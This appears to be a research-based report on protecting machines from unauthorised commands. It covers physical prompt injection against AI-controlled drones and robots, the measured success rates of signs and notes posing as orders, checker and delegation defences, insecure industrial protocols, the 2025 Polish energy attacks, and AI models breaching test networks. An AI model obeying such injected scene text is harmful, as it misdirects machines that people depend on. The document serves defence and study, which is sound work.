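Signed commands, mission files and stop codes protect the orders that people send. They prevent anyone else from directing a machine only if orders are the only way to direct it, which is nearly true of a conventional controller. The pumping station's controller takes commands over one network connection, and its only other input is a number from a level sensor. A false number could start or stop the pumps at the wrong time, but it can't give the controller a new task, because engineers decided in advance how the controller responds to each number.

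A model that takes instructions in ordinary language processes the operator's words and the camera's images together, so text in an image can influence what it does much as the operator's words can. *OpenFlyV2* (2026) describes a quadrotor whose onboard model combines vision, language and flight control, so that its operator can direct it in plain language. Its developers flew it in ten real environments, including factories and parks. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled machines, notes that QR codes, documents, voices and text in the scene can carry instructions to such a model. These inputs normally have no signature that the machine could check.

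### False signals, altered images and written instructions

A false signal gives the machine wrong information. Civilian satellite-navigation receivers generally accept signals without checking who sent them, so an imitation signal could make the port's drone calculate that it is inside the fence when it is over the road. Attackers can also make lidar, which measures distance with laser light, register objects that don't exist, according to *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025).

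A model recognises things using pixel patterns that people may not notice, so someone with a copy of the model can calculate small changes to an image that produce a different answer. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured how much having a copy helps. When the researchers had full access to a model called Qwen2.5-VL, altered images pushed its plans towards the attacker's goal in 94% of tests, while random noise did so in under 3%. Images prepared on that model worked on another model, InternVL, at most 14% of the time, and almost never on GPT-4o.

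These were digital tests in which the researchers could change every pixel, which a person standing in front of a drone can't do. Burbano and colleagues add that small alterations often fail under real-world noise. Even so, the gap between 94% and 14% is a good reason to protect the model file on a drone as carefully as its keys, since an enemy who extracts the file from a wreck has full access to the model.

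An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection by placing readable words where the camera will see them, without a copy of the model. The camera works properly and the model reads the words correctly, so a better camera would not help and might make the words easier to read.

### Experiments with signs and notes

Burbano and colleagues tested signs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL, both vision-language models, which process images and text together. The table shows how often each model made the choice the attacker wanted.

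| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a roof for a drone's emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Find a particular car from the air | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Drive a car | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Stop a robot car at an obstacle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| The same, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

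InternVL looks more resistant, but it also made many of these mistakes when no sign was present. In the driving task, the sign accounts for only about 18 of its 51 percentage points.

The first three tasks used digital images that the researchers had not used when designing the signs. They also ran the landing task in a flight simulator with two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but it chose the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign reading "Safe to land".

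The experiment used a physical robot car and printed signs. A second vehicle blocked the car's way, so the right answer was to stop. The researchers scored the models' answers to photographs from the car's camera, so the figures do not show how often the car would have crashed. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the risk of a collision but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to go forward.

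Burbano and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the model's standing instructions and could test many signs beforehand. Some of their simpler signs failed. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) used plain printed notes without that preparation. They photographed a real table beneath a robot arm, which never moved, and asked three models to put a piece of fruit in the blue basket. They tested each model in 1,800 trials, combining 20 notes, three wordings of the command and three table layouts, with ten repetitions of each combination.

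| Share of trials | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model followed the note | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Model's explanation mentioned the note | 35.1% | 52.1% | 24.2% |
| Model followed the note, if its explanation mentioned it | 76.7% | 56.4% | 20.7% |
| Model followed the note despite a warning to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Model followed the note after a second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
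| Model followed the note when software had covered the text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fruit never went to the wrong basket when the note read "Have a nice day!" The models mentioned nearly every successful note in their explanations, so the first row is roughly the product of the next two. For GPT-4o, 35.1% × 76.7% is about 27%. Qwen did better than GPT-4o because it mentioned fewer notes and followed fewer of those it mentioned.

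Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes posing as official orders worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the command's wording. Spelling out the sorting rule in the command made the problem worse, and Gemini's overall failure rate rose from 21% with the simplest command to 41%. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest this happens because a note can overwrite an explicit rule. Owners therefore can't count on more detailed instructions to solve the problem.

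GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are old models, and their failure rates may not help predict how often the newest models fail. But a small drone can't run the newest models onboard. The vision-language part of OpenFlyV2 has 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), compared with 32 billion for the Qwen model in the table.

One injected text can also affect several machines. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) simulated a team of kitchen robots controlled by GPT-4o-mini. Each request to the model contained every robot's observations, and text inserted into one robot's observations also changed what its teammates did. Making a separate request for each robot reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. The researchers inserted the text directly into the observations, so an attacker who had to get it in through a real camera would probably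 succeed less often. A swarm that shares one planning model could have the same weakness.

### Separating instructions from data

One defence in the table is a warning that tells the model to ignore text in the scene, but GPT-4o still followed some notes in every trial of the most detailed command. Another is a second check, in which the same model judges, in a fresh request, whether the plan matches the operator's command. The third, covering the text, stopped every attack because the model never saw the words, but it also prevents a robot from finding a medicine bottle by its label.

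A machine that ignores all signs is also dangerous. Chang and colleagues give the example of a "turn right" sign, which might guide a car around a roadblock or over a cliff. In their tests, GPT-5 could read text in images very well but usually left it out of its plans, even when the text was a genuine warning. Burbano and colleagues point out that requiring signatures on signs wouldn't solve this, because signatures work only where the machine knows in advance whom to trust. For example, a road worker holding up a stop sign has no key that a passing car would recognise.

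Chang and colleagues' defence uses three requests, which ask the model first to list any instructions in the scene, then to judge whether they deserve attention, and finally to make the plan. With GPT-4o, the defence cut the success rate of misleading signs from 8% to 0.7% and raised the rate at which the model followed helpful ones from 65% to 99%. With DeepSeek-VL, an open model small enough that a robot might run it locally, the model followed only 38% of helpful signs under the defence. The extra requests also take time and computing power, which are limited on a drone.

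A failure rate of 0.7% is low for one sign, but the risk grows with the number of signs. If a drone passed 100 misleading signs and each had an independent 0.7% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.993^100, or about 50%. An attacker who can keep changing a sign may have an even higher chance of success.

A designer could allow unsigned text to make a machine more cautious but never less. The port's drone would then obey a sign warning it away from a crane, whoever put up the sign, but would not treat a roof as safe because of a sign. Anyone could still stop the drone from working by posting a false warning, which would be a nuisance at the port but could be a serious failure if the drone were carrying medicine.

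### Comparing sensors

A drone can check its satellite position against its motion sensors, its altimeter and the camera's view of the ground. If the satellite position jumps 200 metres in one second while the drone is flying at 15 metres per second, something is wrong. When two sensors disagree, there is no way to tell from their readings alone which one is wrong, but with three, the drone can usually reject the reading that doesn't match the other two.

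Small deceptions are harder to catch. If two position estimates each have a typical error (standard deviation) of 3 metres along one axis, the typical difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 metres. An alarm set at three times that, 12.7 metres, would go off falsely in about 0.27% of checks, or about ten times an hour at one check per second. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but let larger deceptions through.

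The sensors also have to work in different ways, because two satellite receivers on one drone would accept the same false signal. A heat sensor could help when the image is altered by something like a strangely patterned jacket, because the person wearing it still gives off heat.

Comparing sensors does little against a written instruction, because every camera correctly shows the sign. The comparison can only test a factual claim written on the sign. For example, a laser rangefinder could measure the debris on the roof marked "Safe to land".

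### A checker outside the model

None of these defences makes the model itself trustworthy. *From bits to atoms* concludes that a language model should not control motors or valves directly. In the alternative design, the model proposes an action, and a simple program with fixed rules approves or rejects it.

Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, describe a checker of this kind. The operator signs a mission much like the file for the attack on the radar vehicle, with permitted actions, areas and an expiry time. For every action that the model proposes, the robot requires

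execute = authorised **and** safe

An authorisation check compares the model's proposed action with the signed mission, and a separate safety check looks for dangers such as collisions. Each piece of information carries a label for its origin, such as "operator" or "camera". Text from the camera may influence the model's proposal, but only the operator or a supervisor can change the destination, by signing a new mission.

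Chepuri and Srivastava use the example of a hospital robot to explain why an authorisation check is needed as well as a safety check. The robot has to take medicine to Station 101, but a printed notice has an instruction to deliver everything to Station 103 instead. The route to Station 103 is safe, so a safety check alone would let the robot deliver the medicine to the wrong place. They wrote eleven unauthorised but physically safe actions, and the safety check allowed them all. Adding the authorisation check blocked all eleven and still allowed seven legitimate actions.

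The researchers then inserted false instructions into the information they gave two language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The checker rejected all 109 actions, but they repeated only five kinds of violation, so they are weaker evidence than 109 distinct violations would be. All the tests ran in software, with no robot.

The experiment also gives little information about wrongful refusals. A checker that wrongly refused a third of legitimate actions would still have about a 6% chance of approving seven in a row. Frequent wrongful refusals would matter because they would tempt operators to switch the checker off.

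The checker enforces the mission exactly as the operator signed it. In one early trial, the researchers meant to let a robot return to base only when its battery was low, but they left that condition out of the mission, so the checker let the robot return at the wrong time. Once they added the condition, the checker rejected the same action. The checker will also enforce a harmful mission if an authorised operator signs it.

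The authorisation check also can't evaluate choices that the mission leaves to the model. If a drone has permission to land on either roof, the check will accept the one with the debris, and only the safety check might reject it. If the police tell a drone to follow a suspect's car and a sign leads the model to choose a different one, following that car may look permitted. Rules are good at enforcing limits on area, speed and time, but the model still has to recognise the right car.

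The checker's own information has to be correct. If false satellite signals show the drone inside the fence when it is outside, the checker will approve a flight it should block. At the pumping station, a rule could forbid any command to stop the last running pump while the water is above 2 metres. That rule needs a level reading the AI can't change, preferably from a separate sensor wired directly to the checker.

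Every command must pass through the checker, and a crash must not let commands bypass it. In Chepuri and Srivastava's design, the checker blocks ordinary actions when anything goes wrong but allows a short list of emergency actions approved in advance, such as stopping or returning to a safe place. A drone's list would have to match the fallback its operators chose for a lost link.

### AI agents that give orders

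An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out the steps towards a goal, often by sending requests to other software. Suppose the port's supervisor asks an agent to find out why the gate alarm went off, and the agent orders a drone to investigate. If the agent logged in with the supervisor's password, the drone would treat the order as hers, and so would anyone who later read the log.

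NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the institute's identity specialists, describes this password sharing as common and warns against it. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it, with narrow permissions and credentials that expire quickly. Authenticating an agent still differs from authenticating a person. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent has no fingerprint and no single body, and that its behaviour can't identify it either, because it may respond differently each time it receives the same request.

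The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a digital token that names both the person who granted the authority and the agent using it. An agent may pass part of its authority to another agent. If *A*₀ is the set of commands the person may give, *A*₁ the set she gives the first agent and *A*₂ the set that agent passes on, then a sound system enforces

*A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀

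so that nobody can pass on a permission they don't have. At the port, the grants might look like this:

| Who holds the authority | Drones | Permitted actions | Area | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | All five | Fly, film, change the map | Whole port | 22:00 |
| Planning agent | 1 and 2 | Fly, film | Whole port | 20:30 |
| Search agent | 2 | Fly, film | The gate | 20:10 |

A misleading sign at the gate could still influence the search agent. The agent's next order would carry a valid token, so the drone would accept it. But the agent could misdirect only one drone near one gate, and only until 20:10. Narrow delegation limits the damage from an injected instruction, even though it doesn't detect the instruction.

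*Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes checking each action, when the agent requests it, against the agent's identity and inherited authority. Some limits also have to cover several agents together. If the pumping station allows only one pump to be off at a time, two agents could each check the record, find every pump running and stop a different one. Two pumps would then be off even though each agent had followed the rule. *Provable Authority* (2026) deals with this by reserving part of the shared limit before issuing a single-use credential. The first agent's request would use up the allowance, so the second agent's request would fail.

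This scheme checks the organisation's current record each time, which is practical in a plant with a reliable network. A drone that has lost its link can't check the record, so it would have to rely on a mission file signed before launch.

Asking a person to approve every step is a poor substitute. An agent that asks for permission every two minutes would make 240 requests in an eight-hour shift. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking, and mentions approving a whole plan in advance as one alternative. The supervisor of the port's agent could approve one flight to the gate and back, and the agent would have to ask again only before doing anything else.

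A log should record who delegated what, which agent acted and which inputs it had received. Without the inputs, an investigator would see a properly authorised order but not the sign that prompted it. In AuthGuard-R, each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changes to old entries can be detected if a copy of the latest hash is stored where an intruder can't change it.

US guidance on these questions is at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST published a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asking the public how to prove an agent's authority for a particular action and how to limit its permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments in November. (The page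 uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the draft uses "AI".) Also in November, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December.

The planned project covers agents that handle office work, security analysis and software development inside an organisation. Its list of possible uses doesn't include drones or industrial controllers. An office agent can usually replace an expired token within seconds, but a drone can't do this while a hill blocks its radio signal.

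## Why do power and water systems still accept unauthenticated commands?

Many controllers in waterworks and substations accept commands without checking who sent them, although few have a language model that a sign could mislead. Their protocols date from a time when the control network was a cable inside a locked building, and anyone who could reach it was presumably an employee.

Modbus, which dates from 1979, is among the simplest control protocols. A Modbus command contains a device number, an action and a value, and takes 12 bytes on an ordinary network. None of those bytes identifies the sender. If a pumping station's controller uses Modbus, it will stop a pump on command from the operator's console, a contractor's laptop or a hacked security camera on the same network.

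Most plant networks now extend well beyond the locked building, through mobile routers, office connections and links that let suppliers do maintenance from home. The equipment also lasts a long time, and WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators*, a notice to US water companies, warns that industry will be working around insecure old protocols for decades. CISA (2025) adds in a buying guide that attackers tend to target particular products rather than organisations, so a weakness in one popular controller puts every site that uses it at risk.

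### What the secure versions add

Secure protocols have existed for more than 20 years. The table shows four that CISA names.

| Secure protocol | Typical use | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Modbus Security | Pumps, meters and small controllers | Certificates at both ends and an encrypted connection; a certificate can also state the sender's role |
| DNP3 Secure Authentication | Links from control centres to substations and pumping stations | A shared-key code for important commands, without encryption |
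| CIP Security | Factory equipment | Authenticated connections between devices, with optional encryption |
| OPC UA | Data exchange between different makers' systems | Signing, encryption and user log-ins, all of which an owner can leave off |

DNP3 Secure Authentication works by challenge and response. Suppose a control centre orders a substation to open a circuit breaker:

1. The substation's controller recognises the command as critical, holds it and replies with a fresh random number.
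2. The control centre computes a code from its secret key, the random number and the command, and sends back the code.
3. The controller computes the same code with its own copy of the key, and opens the breaker only if the two match.

An eavesdropper can't reuse a recorded answer, because the next random number will be different. The controller therefore doesn't need an accurate clock, unlike a drone that relies on timestamps. This exchange adds two messages, so if a slow radio takes half a second to deliver each one, the breaker opens a second later. DNP3 also has a faster mode, in which the control centre attaches the code to the command.

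An owner whose controllers can't run a secure version of Modbus or DNP3 can put a gateway in front of them. The gateway authenticates the traffic that crosses the network and passes the ordinary protocol to the controllers. This is cheaper than replacing the controllers, but anyone who plugs a laptop in behind the gateway can still command them.

### Why Johnny can't authenticate

In February 2026, CISA published *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate*, a study of why so few companies use the secure versions. CISA interviewed infrastructure owners and their staff in water and wastewater, transport, chemicals, energy, and food and agriculture. According to Help Net Security, the interviewees said they wanted authentication, and message signing in particular, because it would stop forged commands.

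Cost was a primary obstacle. Upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the component did originally, sometimes plus a licence fee. Owners may also have to pay for faster hardware, staff training and a system to manage certificates. Many found the costs of continuous monitoring and segmentation (dividing a network into separate parts) easier to predict and justify.

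Certificates were another obstacle because most interviewees found them difficult to set up and maintain, and needed outside help. Often, plant staff manage the field devices and a security team manages the certificates, and neither fully controls renewal. A water company with 400 devices whose certificates last two years would have to renew about four a week, some of them in remote pumping stations.

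Interviewees feared that a controller would drop a critical safety message because a certificate had expired. Some considered ignoring expiry dates at first and enforcing them later. A controller could still reject any command with an invalid signature, but accept a validly signed command with a recently expired certificate and raise an alarm. Someone with a stolen key could then use it for longer, but at a pumping station during a flood, that seems less dangerous than a pump that fails to start.

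They also worried about outages in general, for example if the extra data from encryption overloaded a slow field network.

CISA recommends signing communications widely and encrypting selectively, mainly for passwords and key exchange. It advises owners to work in phases and prioritize remote access and software uploads. It says manufacturers should include secure communication by default and publish test results showing how much delay and traffic it adds. Another reason to prefer signing, according to CISA's zero-trust guide, is that an expired certificate need not halt operations if the messages remain readable.

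Some equipment can't support even signed commands. Richard Groome of the British security company e2e-assure, quoted in Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026), blames hardware limits, suppliers' restrictions and safety certification, which may cover only the software version that was examined. He recommends more monitoring where an owner can't change the protocol. His company sells monitoring, but the advice is reasonable for a controller that will stay in service for another ten years. Monitoring may detect a forged command, though often only after the controller has executed it.

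### The three-millisecond limit

Interviewees also cited IEC 61850, a standard for communication in substations, which requires certain protection messages to arrive within 3 milliseconds of being sent, less than a fifth of one cycle of a 60-hertz supply. Such a message might open a breaker after a short circuit, and if it arrives late, a transformer could burn out.

The security company Dragos took this objection further in an older white paper. It argued that the industry had hardly examined the downsides of cryptography in energy systems and was overdue for a debate on whether applying it generally "does more harm than it does good". Its main example was the protective relay, which detects a fault and trips the breaker.

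The objection is strong against public-key signatures but much weaker against shared-key codes. The dollar chip that Chhetri and colleagues tested took 321 milliseconds to check a signature, over a hundred times the limit. The PC in Lee and colleagues' tests checked a shared-key code in 1.4 microseconds. Even if relays were a hundred times slower, computing the code at one end and checking it at the other would take about 0.28 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the time allowed. IEC 62351 is a series of security standards for power-system communication. Its 2007 rules for these messages called for public-key signatures, but the 2020 edition uses shared-key codes.

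Because one protection message often goes to several relays at once, the relays share a key, and an intruder who controls one relay can forge messages to the others. Using a shared key is still much better than accepting messages from anyone.

The limit also applies to only a small share of a plant's traffic. An order to start a pump or change a pressure setting can usually wait a tenth of a second, so the limit isn't a good reason to leave those orders unsigned.

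### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, attributes all of these attacks to one group and compares them to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

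The attackers entered the farms through the substations that connect them to the grid. Each substation had a device that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway. Its log-in was open to the internet and didn't require a second factor, such as a code from a phone. The attackers later wiped these devices, so CERT Polska couldn't establish exactly how they got in. Some of the devices had contained known software flaws, in certain cases for long periods. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have worked at many of the substations.

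Inside, the attackers found equipment that still had its factory passwords. They loaded corrupted software onto some controllers, which made them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others. They also disabled protection relays at two sites and reset the devices that linked the farms to the distribution companies, which run the local grids. The companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. The attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, but according to CERT Polska, the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

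At some farms, the attackers used a default password to get into and wipe the computers that display the plant's status. Where an owner had set a different password, the attackers tried to break it, failed, and left the computer undamaged. This is unusually direct evidence that changing a default password, a very simple precaution, can protect these computers.

Signed commands would have helped much less at the farms, because the attackers logged in as administrators and the equipment treated them as authorised. Checking signatures on software updates might have helped. The maker of most of the controllers had added such a check, but owners had to turn it on, and none had done so where it was available. (PX4's developers likewise left message signing for others to turn on.) Even with the check on, the attackers might have bypassed it through a flaw that the maker fixed only in a later version.

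Segmentation, which CISA's interviewees found easier to justify, also failed here. Many farms had divided their networks, but the attackers had taken over the firewall that kept the parts separate.

The large heat plant fared better because security software detected and blocked the attackers' attempt to wipe its computers in December 2025. Intruders had been exploring the plant's network since March, though CERT Polska couldn't confirm that they belonged to the same group as the attackers.

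In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* described an attack on a plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers used a wind farm's mobile router to enter a private mobile network that a distribution company ran for its remote equipment. Any device on that network could connect to any other. One of them was a controller at the heat plant that still had its default administrator password, and the attackers used it to reach the plant's own network. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route.

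The attackers explored the plant for a week. At about 7 a.m. on 29 December, they stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. The plant's operators reset the controllers and reloaded backup copies of their programs. Customers didn't lose heat or power, although the attackers were still connected for more than two hours after the repairs began.

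Resetting the controllers also erased their logs. At first the plant's managers blamed contractors doing maintenance that day, and CERT Polska investigated only because it knew about the other attacks. If each stop command had carried the signature of a particular person or console, the managers could have ruled out the contractors much sooner.

CERT Polska recommends blocking connections between devices on private mobile networks and treating any such network that the devices' owner doesn't control as if it were the internet. It found that private mobile networks in Poland commonly allowed these connections, and it believes the practice is widespread elsewhere.

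### What the standards demand

Four sets of rules and guidance address who may command a plant. One is IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems. Another is the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards for the grid, issued by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which are binding and carry fines.

| | User identity | Roles and permissions | Remote access |
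|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443, part 3-3 | Everyone logs in; individual identities from level 2 | Permissions by role from level 2; approval by two people for some actions at level 4 | A second factor from level 3 when the user connects over an untrusted network |
| IEC 62351 | Certificates or keys for users and devices | Standard roles, such as viewer, operator and engineer | Authenticated, encrypted connections for power-system protocols |
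| NERC rules for high- and medium-impact systems | Log-ins, and a list of everyone with access to a shared account | Access according to need, with regular reviews | An intermediate computer, encryption and a second factor |
| CISA's zero-trust guide | Individual accounts where possible; a secure store for shared passwords | The least access that a job requires | One hardened entry computer with a second factor |

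The levels in IEC 62443 range from 1, which protects against casual or accidental misuse, to 4, which protects against expert attackers with extensive resources. The owner chooses a target level for each part of the plant after assessing the risk. The standard requires cryptographic protection of messages only at level 3 and above, so a plant can meet level 2 while its controllers still accept unsigned commands. It also prohibits access controls from blocking essential functions, and CISA insisted on emergency access out of the same concern.

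IEC 62351 goes furthest towards letting a device check whether a user is authorized to give a command. A user's certificate can contain a role, so a substation controller can let an engineer change its settings but refuse the same request from someone with view-only permission. But the standard is binding only where a law or contract requires it, and old equipment can't read the certificates.

NERC's rules require a company to remove a dismissed worker's remote access to the more important systems within 24 hours, but allow up to 30 days to change the shared passwords the worker knew on high-impact systems. The rules don't cover waterworks, and even if they did, the pumping station's former technician might still have had a working password for weeks.

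Most single wind and solar farms are also too small to count as high- or medium-impact, so the rule requiring a second factor would not have covered many sites like those in Poland. *Broken Barriers*, a blog post by the remote-access vendor Agilicus, warned owners of low-impact sites about CIP-003-9, a newer standard that took effect in April 2026. It requires them to be able to detect suppliers' remote connections and cut them off, but not to use a second factor. None of NERC's rules requires a substation to check a signature on every command.

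Zero trust would remove the assumption that a device can be trusted merely because it is on the company's network. NERC's *Zero Trust Security for Electric Operating Technology* (2023), a nonbinding white paper, explains this principle, and CISA's voluntary guide of April 2026 adapts it to equipment that can't check identities. The guide strongly recommends that all remote users connect through a single hardened computer, called a jump host, which requires a second factor and can record the session, with no changes to the old controllers behind it.

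The guide also advises against connecting the plant's log-in system to the office's, because intruders who steal office passwords could then use them in the plant. For critical systems, it recommends requiring a second factor before anyone changes a controller's software or logic, and notes that physical access often serves as that factor. For example, an engineer might have to turn a key at the controller, which a remote attacker can't do.

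A jump host is only as secure as its own log-in. The large Polish heat plant had jump hosts, but its remote-access gateway stored passwords for some of them. The attackers logged in to the gateway without a second factor and reached those jump hosts without typing another password.

### AI inside the plant

AI gives owners a reason to open new connections into these networks. In their December 2025 principles, CISA and eight partner agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

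They prefer one-way data flow, in which the plant sends its readings to the AI system but the AI system has no standing connection back to the plant. A hardware device called a data diode can enforce this by letting signals travel in only one direction. Someone who took over the AI system would then have no direct way to send the plant a command.

At the pumping station, a model in the office could use the readings and a weather forecast to recommend lowering the water level before a storm. An operator would then decide whether to enter the command. If the model were wrong, or someone had tampered with the forecast, the operator might enter a harmful command under her own name. One-way flow therefore protects against intruders much better than against bad advice. It also rules out direct control by an AI system outside the plant, which would need an inbound connection.

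Human approval suits slower decisions, such as changing a pressure limit, because nobody can approve a protection message in 3 milliseconds. Frequent false alarms also wear down an operator's attention, and the agencies advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks a pump every hour, raises a false alarm in 1% of checks, and detects two real faults a year. It will raise about 88 false alarms in that year, so only about one alarm in 45 will be real.

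The agencies also want owners to decide in advance how badly a model may perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation, and to plan how to bypass the model if it fails. The pumping station could go back to starting its pumps when a float reaches a set height. Somebody would have to maintain the float, and manual operation would need staff who have kept up the skill.

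Some suppliers now build AI into their devices, some of which need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise owners to negotiate for the right to switch AI features off and to ask whether the product can run without a constant link to the supplier. Like NIST, they recommend giving the AI its own identity, which should also appear in the plant's logs.

### How cheap an attack has become

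Few skilled attackers have taken an interest in small waterworks, and this has probably protected many of them more than their defences have. AI is weakening that protection. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which the institute planted no way in for attackers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped design it.

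OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median cost was $168, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

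The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The lack of defenders may matter most, since security software stopped the wiping of computers at the large Polish heat plant. Zero Energy also imitates the office network of a research company, so the result doesn't show that the models can operate a turbine or a pump.

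Cooling Tower, another AI Security Institute test, does include industrial controls. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview couldn't complete it, but the institute noted that the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version completed the test in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Once intruders get past the office network, controllers that accept commands from any sender do little to stop them.

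AI models still fail against well-defended targets in some tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". Few small waterworks are likely to be defended to that standard.

Attempts on 1,000 waterworks would cost $168,000 at $168 each. An attacker would first need a model without working safeguards. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, meaning it can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened its protections before releasing the model in September.

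Such protections are harder to maintain on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The AI Security Institute found that in 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, and that the gap has since narrowed. An open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would arrive between March and July 2027 if it followed with the same lag. The institute cautions that its findings don't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

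*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now. Owners can use AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems, but they have to be more careful than an attacker. CISA warns that an ordinary network scan can knock an old controller offline, so they may need to test on spare equipment or wait for a maintenance shutdown.

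## What do current rules require of the people who operate these systems?

A signature can show which key approved a command, but an organisation has to check whether the person holding the key is competent, trustworthy and alert. Rules for AI weapons and for AI in infrastructure mostly require training but leave its content to whoever runs the system. Older licensing rules for people who run reactors, grids and civil drones are more specific about exams and renewal. Only the reactor rules require substantial checks that someone is fit to work on a given day.

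### Two versions of Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is the main US rule on autonomous functions in weapons. In 2023 the Department of Defense replaced the 2012 version and dropped its clause on broken communications. The table compares the other requirements in the two versions.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders | Design must reflect the possible harm from "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | Design must reflect the possible harm from "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" |
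| Tamper protection and security | Anti-tamper mechanisms and "information assurance" | Anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, with repeated cyber testing |
| Attacks on the AI itself | No rule | The AI must withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing |
| Interface | Understandable to trained operators, with "traceable" feedback on the system's status | Also makes clear which actions fall to the operator and which to the system; feedback must be "transparent" |
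| Operator training | The armed services certify it | The same |

"Interfering" covers more than "loss of control", because someone can interfere with a drone without taking it over, by jamming its command link or sending a false satellite signal that pulls it off course. Another clause became vaguer. The 2012 text required weapons to be robust enough to minimise failures that could hand control to unauthorised parties, while the 2023 text refers only to failures. Its glossary counts enemy cyberattacks, jamming and decoys as causes of failure, so intruders are still covered. But the glossary also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels. That definition clearly covers an intruder who turns a weapon on the wrong target, but arguably not one who switches it off or secretly watches through its camera.

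Neither version of the directive requires a weapon to authenticate commands. Designers must provide "appropriate" protection, in proportion to the harm an intruder or a mistaken attack could cause, and the directive refers them to the department's general cybersecurity instruction. It could have required a result, for example that a weapon refuse an order to attack from anyone without the authority to give it, even though it covers too many kinds of weapon to reasonably name a protocol.

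The directive exempts unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply to a scout drone, even though a false report from the scout could lead to a strike. It also exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones. That exemption might cover a drone that a pilot steers into its target through an optical fibre.

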